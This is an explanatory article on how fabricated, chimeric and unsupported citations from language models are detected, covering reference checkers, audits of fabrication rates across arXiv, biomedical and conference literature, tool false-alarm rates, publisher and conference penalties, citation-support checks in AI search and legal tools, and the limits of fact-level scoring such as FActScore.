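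The estimate is right only if the decoys resemble the real records that have no match. A similar test for citations could take references that a language model is known to have invented and count how many the matcher links to real papers. Randomly assembled references would be too easy for the matcher to reject.

A linkage program can also require agreement on certain critical fields, whatever the total score. Crossref does this when it matches the names of research funders to an official register. If the program identifies a country in the name, the matched organisation has to be in that country. Crossref's *Matching funders in scholarly metadata* explains that leaving out this check would have caused many false matches. The program can also return no match, because Crossref considers a wrong match more harmful than a missing one.

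For citations, the first author is an obvious candidate for a critical field. In the worked example, requiring agreement on the author would reject 3% of genuine references. That share grows with each further required field, reaching about 30% if all four must agree.

The easiest remedy is to show which fields agree alongside the total. The program already has this information because it compares the fields before adding up the weights. A reviewer who sees only "58%" can't tell what went wrong, but one who also sees that the title, year and venue agree and the first author doesn't can compare the two names.

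The degree of disagreement also matters. Sayers and colleagues score the similarity of "Steele" and "Steel" at 0.83 because one of six letters is missing. A reviewer could reasonably treat that as a typing error, but a typing error wouldn't explain a first author whose name appears nowhere in the paper's record.

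## How can a citation made of real parts be exposed?

A reference checker is a program that looks up each entry of a reference list in publication indexes. Record linkage can find the paper an entry most resembles, but someone still has to judge whether the differences are accidental errors or fabrications. İlter described this process in unusual detail while auditing 50 survey papers about language models. All 50 came from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. İlter found nine chimeric references.

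One of the nine cites a nonexistent paper on REPE, a real method for helping software understand spoken requests in several languages.

| Field | In the citation | In the real paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment for Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling" | "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners: … through Representation-Level and Prediction-Level Alignment" |
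| Authors | Zhang, Chen and Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou |
| Venue | EMNLP conference, main proceedings | ACL conference, short papers |
| Year | 2024 | 2024 |
| DOI | Right form for the EMNLP proceedings | A different DOI |

Most of these elements look fine alone. The method exists, the EMNLP conference took place in 2024, and someone called Chen co-wrote the real paper. The invented title also describes the right subject, because detecting a speaker's intent and filling in the details ("slots") are the main tasks in this field. A checker can expose the citation only by finding the real paper's record and comparing the whole entry with it.

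### From the entry to a verdict

The checker first splits the entry into authors, title, venue, year and identifier. This is difficult because text extracted from a PDF can lose its spaces or break words across lines. Stringhini and Blackburn, in *Is This the Real Life?*, describe a checker called Hallucinator, which has rules for 20 citation formats. They ran it on 50 NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had found fabricated citations, and it flagged 172 of 2,649 references. They checked the flags by hand and found that 107 references were hallucinated and 65 were false alarms. Parsing errors caused 32 of the false alarms, for instance when a journal's name spilled into the title. İlter avoided most such errors by reading the LaTeX files used to produce the PDFs, but reviewers often have only the PDF.

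If the entry has a DOI, the checker looks it up in the DOI system. This exposes invented DOIs. In one AI-generated citation that Naddaf and Quill analyze, the DOI began like others from the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* but led nowhere. The lookup doesn't catch a real DOI that belongs to another paper. A DOI that fails to resolve also doesn't prove that the citation is fabricated, because the ACM Digital Library, a large computer-science collection, displays some unregistered identifiers as DOIs.

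The next step compares the cited title with the title registered under the identifier. İlter's program measured how many characters would have to change to turn one title into the other. It accepted titles that were at least 85% similar and classed those between 50% and 85% as partial matches. Two long titles can be 90% similar and still differ in one important word, so the program also required each longer word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the registered one. The audit found 30 real works cited with an identifier that led to a different paper, an error that checking only whether the identifier exists would have missed.

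But two of the nine chimeric references have the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distort. One is for Self-Refine, a technique in which a model revises its own answers, but it has an invented author list and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. The other adds two co-authors to a paper about a test called CodeMixBench, changes its title and lists it as a conference paper. A reader who follows either identifier will find a real paper on the right subject with a similar title, so the identifier makes the citation more convincing.

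If no identifier confirms the work, the checker searches for its title. For five of the nine chimeric references, the title was too altered for the search to find the real paper, so the program had no authors to compare. Searches also commonly fail for genuine work, and İlter found 19 real publications that the indexes had missed. Google Scholar covers more, but a listing there proves little without the paper itself, since Stringhini and Blackburn found hallucinated references that were listed because other papers had cited them.

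A title search can also find a match for a false reference. Stringhini and Blackburn asked ChatGPT 5.2 for prominent papers on fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs by feeding programs unexpected inputs. One result, a paper on a tool called QSYM, had the right title, conference and year but invented authors. İlter's program would have verified this reference, because it accepted any work whose title matched and compared authors only when the title didn't match. It verified 8,645 references by title alone. The audit therefore couldn't count real titles with false authors, which are common when models cite from memory.

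Comparing authors closes this gap if the checker compares all of them. The QSYM paper's first author is Insu Yun, and ChatGPT's list began with "Sang Kil Yun", so checking only the first surname would miss the error. A stricter test raises more false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* used a program that flagged 1,278 references whose author lists seemed not to match the ACM's records. The program had linked 450 of them to the wrong record. Of the other 828, only 225 had a real error in the author list, usually a missing name. In another 229, the printed reference was right and the ACM's digital copy of it was wrong.

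İlter's author comparison wasn't much more precise. It flagged 67 references whose titles were similar to a real paper's but whose authors were different. Only two of these were chimeric, and two others were fabrications that İlter couldn't trace to a real work. The comparison also missed two of the chimeric references it was used on, because each shared enough authors with a real paper to look like a retitled version of it.

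A person reviews any reference still in doubt. İlter reviewed 326 references, using Claude to prepare the verdicts, and searched for 46 of them individually. The other 280 verdicts relied on the record already found, the entry itself and general knowledge of the literature. People can also be fooled. At the ICWSM conference on social computing, one hallucinated citation was so plausible that the researcher it credited, one of the conference's chairs, had to check their own publication record to rule it out.

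### Thirteen fabrications in 9,012 references

The 50 surveys contained 9,281 references. İlter set aside 269 that cited web pages, software and similar material or that the program couldn't check. Thirteen of the remaining 9,012 (0.14%) were fabricated. Nine were the chimeric references, and the other four matched no publication that İlter could trace. Four more references remained unresolved, and counting them as fabricated would raise the rate to 0.19%.

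The first automated pass marked 49 references as either not found or carrying the identifier of a different work. These results look most like fabrication, but they included only five of the 13 fabricated references. The other eight were marked as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real papers. A tool that reported only the 49 would have missed those eight, and about nine in ten of its reports would have been wrong.

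Eleven of the 13 fabrications came from two papers, while 46 papers had none. One of the two lists the same pair of invented co-authors on two references. The other credits real systems to people with generic names such as "Smith, George" and "Huang, Lisa". İlter thinks independent human mistakes are unlikely to explain these clusters, but the references can't show how they came about.

The clustering also makes the 0.14% rate less certain than it looks, because İlter's 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25% comes from a formula that treats the references as independent. Without those two surveys, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Nobody else checked the verdicts, and the surveys all come from one field and a period of about four and a half months.

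In the first version of the paper, published in January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of citations could not be traced, about 120 times the corrected rate. That audit used a program to extract citations from PDFs. When the space between a DOI and the next word was missing, the program looked up both as one identifier, found no match, and recorded a hallucination. Titles that had lost their spaces also failed to match, and the program treated fragments of tables as references. It extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

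After a reader asked about the figures, İlter traced all 939 supposed phantom references. The new program matched 652 to the works they appeared to cite. Another 208 did not correspond to anything in the reference lists, and none of the remaining 79 was fabricated. The original audit had therefore found none of the 13 real fabrications, nine of which were in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing. High estimates based on PDFs deserve suspicion unless someone has checked a sample of the flagged references by hand.

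### What larger audits count

Larger audits give very different rates, partly because their definitions of fabrication differ. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. They compared each reference with the record for its identifier and counted a mismatched reference as fabricated if no database contained the work.

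Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for each reference's title. This search always misses some genuine references, so they measured how far the share of references not found had risen above its level before ChatGPT. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, counted citations of works that don't exist and citations of real works that gave a substantially wrong author list, but ignored wrong years and venues.

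| Audit | What it covered | Share of references | Does a real title with false authors count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topaz and colleagues | 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, 2023 to early 2026 | 0.004% | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in four collections, 2020 to 2025 | 0.21% to 1.91% in August 2025 | No |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers at four computer-science conferences | Usually below 1% | Yes, if the list is substantially wrong |
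| İlter | 9,012 references in surveys on language models | 0.14% | Only if the title also differs |

The gap between the first two rows is surprising because both audits covered PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of the archive's references were fabricated in August 2025, or roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of that year.

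The difference probably comes from the identifiers. According to Practical Neurology, the *Lancet* audit left out references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried another paper's. Topaz and colleagues estimated that 91% of the references they called fabricated really were, but didn't estimate how many they missed, so their 4,046 cases are a reliable minimum. The trend is more informative than the total. Affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

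Zhao and colleagues' method should catch many more invented works, but it can't identify which references are fabricated. It also assumes failures to match real references stayed equally common. If authors began citing more obscure sources after 2022, the method would count some of those as hallucinations. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because unmatched titles were more common in papers whose wording suggested AI use. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

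Neither audit counts citations that pair a real title with invented authors. Zhao and colleagues, citing an earlier estimate, consider these relatively few, but the NeurIPS test of Hallucinator suggests they matter. Its published counts imply that between 14 and 46 of the 107 hallucinated references had a real title and the wrong authors.

Russinovich and colleagues' definition suits partial fabrications better. It counts false authors but not mismatched years or venues, which often have innocent causes. By this measure, about one in twenty papers at the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences contained at least two likely hallucinated references. That estimate depends on the accuracy of their checker, RefChecker, which looks up references in several indexes and then, according to Russinovich's documentation, uses a language model to check suspicious ones by searching the web.

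The audits also differ on how fabrications are spread across papers. İlter found most of them in two papers, while Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mainly from papers with a few unmatched references in an otherwise sound list. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers likewise had only one or two fabricated references. İlter's sample of 50 papers is too small to challenge this pattern.

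### Five tools and their false alarms

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested RefChecker, Hallucinator and three other free tools on the reference lists of three documents. They had already checked all 104 references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, false authors and DOIs that didn't resolve. The last column of the table applies each tool's error rates to a collection in which 0.14% of references are fabricated.

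| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | False alarms per true one at 0.14% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 362 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 353 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 311 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 711 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 357 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference, but it flagged half of the good ones. HalRef did no better than chance, since it flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the good ones. Its developer designed it for papers in one conference format, which may partly explain the result.

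The last column applies each tool's rates in this test to İlter's 9,012 references, of which 13 were fabricated and 8,999 were not. RefChecker would catch 12.6 of the fabrications (13 × 32/33) and flag 4,563 of the other references (8,999 × 36/71). That is about 360 false alarms for each fabrication caught, or about 91 false alarms per survey. The tools differ greatly in how many problems they catch, but all of them would raise at least 300 false alarms for each fabrication caught, because good references outnumber fabricated ones by almost 700 to 1.

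These ratios are probably too pessimistic, mainly because 39 of the 71 good references came from a single document. If a tool misreads that document's format, it can make dozens of errors at once. Random variation matters less. If errors were independent, RefChecker's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 62%, which would still mean 280 to 440 false alarms per true one.

Badalova and Mayr also defined a problem more broadly than fabrication, so the tools might catch a different share of the fabrications İlter found. RefChecker sorts its results into errors, warnings and suspected hallucinations, and Badalova and Mayr don't say which of these they counted as a flag. A warning about a publication year is much less serious than a suspected hallucination.

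Hallucinator did far better in its developers' own test on the NeurIPS papers, where it wrongly flagged 65 of about 2,530 good references, or 2.6%, compared with 39% in Badalova and Mayr's test. At that rate, there would be about 20 false alarms per true one instead of 311. Other users may not do as well, because the developers know how to set up their tool and it covers computer science well.

İlter's audit found 13 fabrications by reviewing 326 references, which is 24 false leads for each fabrication, even with clean source files. That much checking is tedious but feasible, whereas having to check half of every reference list would defeat the purpose of using a tool.

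Ranking papers by how suspicious they look can reduce the work of checking. Naddaf and Quill describe an analysis in which a commercial tool scored more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious. Of these, 65 contained at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, and 22 were false alarms that contained only genuine references. The other 13 were unclear, some because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

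The base rate of fabrication also depends on how authors find their references. If every reference in a list is real, even a good checker's accusations of fabrication will all be wrong. The librarian Aaron Tay checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools that retrieve real papers before citing them. A checker flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven existed. Most had a different title in another version or lacked a DOI.

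General chatbots can also check references. Ali and Elawady planted 20 fabrications among 100 citations from student dissertations and asked two chatbots to find them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten non-existent works, and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one whose title closely resembled a real paper's. The other ten fabrications mixed real and false details, and Ali and Elawady report only that Claude caught several of these. They don't report how many of the 80 genuine citations the chatbots flagged. That number could be large, since GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, labelled nearly half of legitimate citations as hallucinated in a test covered by The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.

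### Penalties for fabricated references

A false alarm does little harm if a person checks it before anyone acts on it. That check became more important in 2026, when arXiv and several conferences adopted or began applying severe penalties for fabricated references.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced its policy on X in May. Authors are responsible for a paper's entire contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). ArXiv bans them for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output (quoted in 404 Media). Hallucinated references count as such evidence. After the ban, Tay explains, a peer-reviewed venue must accept any further paper before they can post it on arXiv.

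ArXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report others, according to CERN Courier (2026). Enforcement will probably be patchy. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 79% of non-existent citations had got past arXiv's moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported that research-integrity experts supported the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale.

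The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference after final checks found more than 100 that cited non-existent work. An automated system flagged possible problems, and senior organisers then reviewed every flagged citation. ACL calls such references a clear violation of its publication ethics, "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". The organisers later announced that the affected papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

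Other venues have similar rules. ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them. Stringhini and Blackburn rejected eight of 408 submissions to the ACSAC security conference, each with several fabricated references. They argue that letting authors fix the references isn't enough, because the AI-generated claims they supported would stay in the paper. Publishers' policies vary more. Naddaf and Quill report that Springer Nature withdraws submissions with hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors neither affect the conclusions nor suggest wider misconduct.

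The penalties are likely to affect newcomers most. Zhao and colleagues report that on arXiv, last authors whose papers had hallucinated citations had 62% fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers. A year's ban or a lost conference paper can be a serious setback for a researcher with few publications.

ACL's rule requires evidence that the cited work doesn't exist. ArXiv's also requires evidence that the authors failed to check a model's output. Chimeric references are hard to judge under both rules. The REPE paper in the citation doesn't exist, but whoever cited it could reply that they meant the real one and got the details wrong. Similarly, a co-author of the dental paper called its garbled reference to Guillaume Cabanac's work "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion", and the journal corrected the reference to cite Cabanac's preprint. At ACL, the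 authors might have lost their place at the conference over a reference like that.

An author's name that looks invented can also be an innocent error. One reference in İlter's audit credits a *Nature* article about generative AI to "Jo, A.", although Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden wrote it. A program that compares authors would flag this as a real title with a false author. İlter suspects that software collecting publication data mistook part of the illustrator's name, Pawel Jońca, for an author's, and counted the reference as a metadata error, not a fabrication.

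## Does the cited source say what the answer claims?

A citation can give the correct title, authors, year and DOI for a work that doesn't contain the claim it's cited for. A reference checker will pass this citation, so catching the error requires comparing the claim with the source's text.

Suppose an answer cites a trial report with this passage, made up for illustration:

> We gave 240 adults with mild insomnia either the supplement or a placebo. Those who took the supplement fell asleep nine minutes sooner on average. We did not measure how long they slept.

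The table shows four claims that an answer might attach to it.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a trial of 240 adults with mild insomnia, a supplement helped people fall asleep sooner | Full support | The passage contains every part of the claim |
| The supplement helped adults with mild insomnia fall asleep sooner and sleep longer | Partial support | The trial didn't measure how long they slept |
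| The supplement had no effect on how quickly the adults fell asleep | Contradiction | They fell asleep nine minutes sooner |
| The supplement is safe during pregnancy | Silence | The passage doesn't mention pregnancy |

If the cited source contradicts the claim, the answer misstates its own evidence. If the source doesn't address the claim, the citation is wrong, but the claim remains unresolved because another source may support it.

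Many evaluations merge these two outcomes. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had human assessors choose between full support, partial support and no support. The assessors were judging entries to a competition in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them.

Evaluations also score partial support differently. Thakur and colleagues would give the claim about sleeping longer half a point. The claim would pass the test in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, because that test counts a citation as relevant if the source supports "some key points" of the statement. It would fail a test that required support for every part. These differences make rates of citation support hard to compare across studies.

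### How an automated check works

A program pairs each claim with its citation, fetches the cited page and finds the relevant passages. A language model then judges whether those passages entail the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passages must also accept the claim. In their instructions to the model, Thakur and colleagues suggest asking whether one could accurately put "according to the citation" in front of the claim.

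In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues have a model copy out every passage in the source that supports a sentence in the answer. A program confirms that the copied words occur in the source, which stops the model from inventing evidence. The model then judges whether the passages support the whole sentence, and a person can review that verdict without rereading the entire source.

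A citation checker can make mistakes when matching claims to sources. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, assign a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often cite this way, but the rule can match a sentence to an unrelated source. Their program also checks each sentence against one source at a time, so a sentence that combines facts from two sources can fail against both.

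The program may also see only part of the source. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) couldn't retrieve about 15% of the pages that AI systems cited, because of paywalls and dead links. For a paywalled paper, a program can often read only the abstract. A claim about a side effect reported only in the results section would then look unsupported. A false claim could also pass, for example if the abstract reports that a drug worked and a later section explains that it worked only in men.

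### Claims stronger than the evidence

When a sentence makes more than one claim, the cited source often supports only part of it. One answer in Thakur and colleagues' data said that the singer John Mayer was 11 years older than Taylor Swift and that the age difference strained their relationship. The cited passage mentioned the age gap but not the strain. Both the human assessor and the automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, marked the sentence as partially supported.

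Other overstatements change only a word or two. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took passages cited in answers. For each passage, they paired a claim it supports with a slightly stronger one it doesn't. Here are three of the stronger claims.

| Cited passage | Overstated claim | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague | Men were more susceptible | The hedge |
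| A trial in children with convulsive status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure | A claim about status epilepticus patients in general | The population |
| Each Ebola patient typically infects about 1.5 to 2.0 others | Each patient infects 2.0 others | The precision |

When an answer changes the population a study covered, the error is easy to miss because the numbers can all be right. Suppose the drug in the epilepsy trial stopped 70% of seizures. A search of the paper would find the 70%, but the figure would apply only to children. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that automated systems rarely specify a claim's population, time interval or measure before testing it.

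Wang and colleagues gave 198 such pairs to four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. When asked only how well the passage supported the claim, the models failed to score the accurate claim higher in 47.2% of comparisons. The failure rate fell to 24.5% when they were asked whether the claim was stronger than the evidence. Listing the kinds of overstatement to look for didn't reduce it further, so a general warning seems to be enough.

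The failures under the stricter prompt, which allowed only a pass or a fail, were almost all ties. Judging by the published averages, the model rated the overstated claim above the accurate one in about one comparison in 792. In the other failures, it gave both claims the same verdict or gave no usable answer. A tie could mean that the model accepted both claims and missed the overstatement, or that it rejected both and raised a false alarm about the accurate one. Wang and colleagues chose passages that are easy to overstate, so judges probably make fewer such errors on ordinary answers.

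### Real cases, false holdings

A legal citation usually relies on a case's holding, which is what the court decided. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested how well AI tools report holdings. They put 202 legal questions to GPT-4 and to three commercial research tools that retrieve documents before answering, and scored the answers by hand. One vendor, LexisNexis, had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". That could be true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

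Magesh and colleagues call a correct answer "misgrounded" if it misinterprets its source or cites one that doesn't apply. Their example is an answer that correctly describes a constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police interrogation. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was either false or misgrounded. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. These rates don't separate misgrounded answers from false ones, and they describe products from spring 2024.

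The Westlaw tool attributed a rule about repaying fraudulent loans to the US Supreme Court, which had held the opposite. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, the tool presented the defendant's announced policy as the court's ruling.

Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state land a crime and cited *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck that law down. An automated support check would probably miss this error, because the court's opinion does describe the law, and a check limited to the matching paragraphs would find full support. Judges often set out a law or an argument at length before rejecting it, so a support check has to cover the outcome of the case as well as the matching passage.

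Lawyers have since filed briefs that attribute false quotations to real cases. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, opposing lawyers reported 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. When the court demanded an explanation, the lawyer responsible submitted more false citations. Judge Katherine Polk Failla imposed case-ending sanctions in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026).

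An Oregon appeals court penalizes a false quotation more heavily than an invented case. Its formula sets a penalty of $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each made-up quotation or misstatement of the law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the formula gave at least $16,500 in a case with 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations, though the court capped the penalty.

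Opposing lawyers don't always catch these errors. In a 2025 California case, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. The ABA Journal reports that the other side apparently hadn't noticed them until the court raised the matter, and that the court refused to award that side legal fees. A program could have found the false quotations by searching each opinion for the exact words. A misstated holding is harder to find because someone has to work out what the court decided.

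### Citation support in AI search

Research agents are AI systems that search the web many times and write long reports with citations. Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. For each citation, they tested whether the link worked, whether the page covered the claim's topic, and whether it supported the claim. A language model judged the last two tests. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

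| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's citations nearly always led to a working page on the right subject, but more than half of its claims failed the support check. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored below their predecessors. The test was strict because a claim failed if the judge was uncertain, and the pairing rules probably caused some failures too.

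Letting models search more made their citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models confuse facts from different pages when there are too many to combine. The figures at the 2-call limit may be unreliable, since GPT-5.4's 79% could come from as few as 14 citations, but support also fell for both models between 10 and 150 calls.

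Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested public products in August 2025 with 303 questions, some on debated issues and some from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. They measured how often a cited page supported the statement beside it. The figure was 79% for GPT-5's deep research mode, 72% for YouChat's, 62% for Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode, 58% for Perplexity's research mode, and 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. The paper gives two different figures for Gemini, 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text.

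An answer's citations can be accurate while many of its statements have no good source. Most of the citations in YouChat's research reports were accurate, but about 75% of the relevant statements had no support in any of the listed sources.

Other benchmarks give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises results from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 difficult research tasks, where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so harder questions are unlikely to explain their much lower figures. The systems differed, but different scoring rules probably explain part of the gap.

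For ordinary searches, the best evidence concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. At the request of *The New York Times*, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested them on 1,609 factual questions (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). About 91% of the overviews were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The cited text supported 67% of the 4,876 individual claims.

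One Google AI overview said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, which reprints the *Times* report, the overview cited three pages. A Facebook page gave no opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia article gave both years.

The *Times* also reported that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% after Google upgraded from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Webb's breakdown shows that this comparison covers only 158 questions and that the percentages are shares of all answers. Among correct answers, the share rose from about 42% to 60%, which is still a large increase. Google objected that the questions don't resemble real searches and that the test contains errors. Oumi compared claims only with the fragments of text that Google's links pointed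 to, so it would have missed support elsewhere on the page.

### Unsupported or invented?

A claim that fails a support check may still have come from a real source. Hirsch and colleagues traced such failures in three open-source research systems whose AI agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, the agent that writes the report. But only about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, meaning sentences that its notes didn't fully support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or relying on a note that had none.

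Errors were much more common when an agent combined several pages. AI-Q made mistakes in 3.8% of the snippets it extracted from single pages, but in 62% of the sentences it wrote to summarise all the pages from a search. Hirsch and colleagues then gave the orchestrator the original snippets instead of notes and told it to avoid uncited information. With these changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about 5 percentage points.

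*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that chatbots' answers mix cited evidence, uncited search results and material from memory. ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.35 to 3.47 for factuality when the cited sources supported them, and almost as high, 3.33, when only an uncited search result did. A failed support check therefore proves that the citation is bad, but it is much weaker evidence that the model invented the claim.

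### Do automated judges agree with people?

Most of these rates for AI search depend on a language model's verdicts. Thakur and colleagues ran the largest comparison of such verdicts with human judgments, using 6,742 pairs of sentences and cited passages. GPT-4o and the human assessors chose the same label out of three in 56% of cases. If both had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed about 34% of the time.

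GPT-4o was also more lenient than the assessors, which is a serious weakness in a tool for finding bad citations. It found no support in 18% of the pairs, while the assessors found none in 35%. Even if the assessors agreed with all of its "no support" verdicts, GPT-4o would still have given at least partial credit to 48% of the citations they rejected.

The assessors weren't always right, though. Another person rechecked 537 of the pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than with the original assessors (0.07). Both values are low, so people also disagree about what counts as support. In a separate set of 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict before choosing, and their agreement with it rose to 72%. The model may have helped them avoid mistakes, or they may have deferred to it.

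Newer judges seem to do better, but the samples are small. In Hirsch and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini matched the final human label for 76% of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62, fairly close to the 0.71 between human annotators. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts with human ones on 100 checks and found a correlation of 0.62. Webb reports error rates of 0% to 3% for Oumi's judge, from a hand check of 25 correct overviews.

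None of these comparisons tested the judges against specialists in the subject of each claim. Magesh and colleagues did use legal experts, who agreed with one another on 85% of 48 answers. But the researchers considered automated scoring unsuitable for legal work and didn't test it.

Automated judges are more reliable for comparing systems than for checking a single citation. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 45 competition entries in a similar order, because individual errors cancel out over hundreds of citations. Checking whether a particular source supports a particular claim still requires reading the source.

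## What if every fact in a passage is true?

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so researchers usually split it up, check each claim and report the share that pass. *FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) applied this method to biographies written by chatbots. It split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. For example, "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" contains three: she was born in Poland, she was a physicist and she won two Nobel Prizes. It then checked whether Wikipedia supported each fact.

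FActScore = atomic facts that Wikipedia supports ÷ all atomic facts

ChatGPT scored only 58% in 2023. Human checking is slow, so Min et al. also built an automated version, which estimated the score with an error of less than 2%. They used it on 6,500 answers from 13 models. Having people check those answers would have cost $26,000.

Researchers still use the method. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on training models with artificial text, uses it to score answers about 500 Wikipedia subjects, with another model doing the splitting and checking. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a later version called SAFE rewrites vague references such as "he" and drops irrelevant claims, while another, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could verify.

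The score has known weaknesses. It measures how much of an answer is right, not how much the answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Padding also raises the score. If four of an answer's ten facts are false, it scores 60%, but adding ten trivial true facts raises this to 80%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists three assumptions behind the method: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact is equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself.

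A fourth assumption is that a passage is true if every fact in it is true. This assumption fails when the details are true but the connection between them is invented.

### Two men called Dick Hanley

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. The answer gave his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970. A swimmer called Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and another man of that name, an American football coach, died in 1970. Wikipedia supports every fact in the biography, so the biography scores 100% even though it describes a man who never existed.

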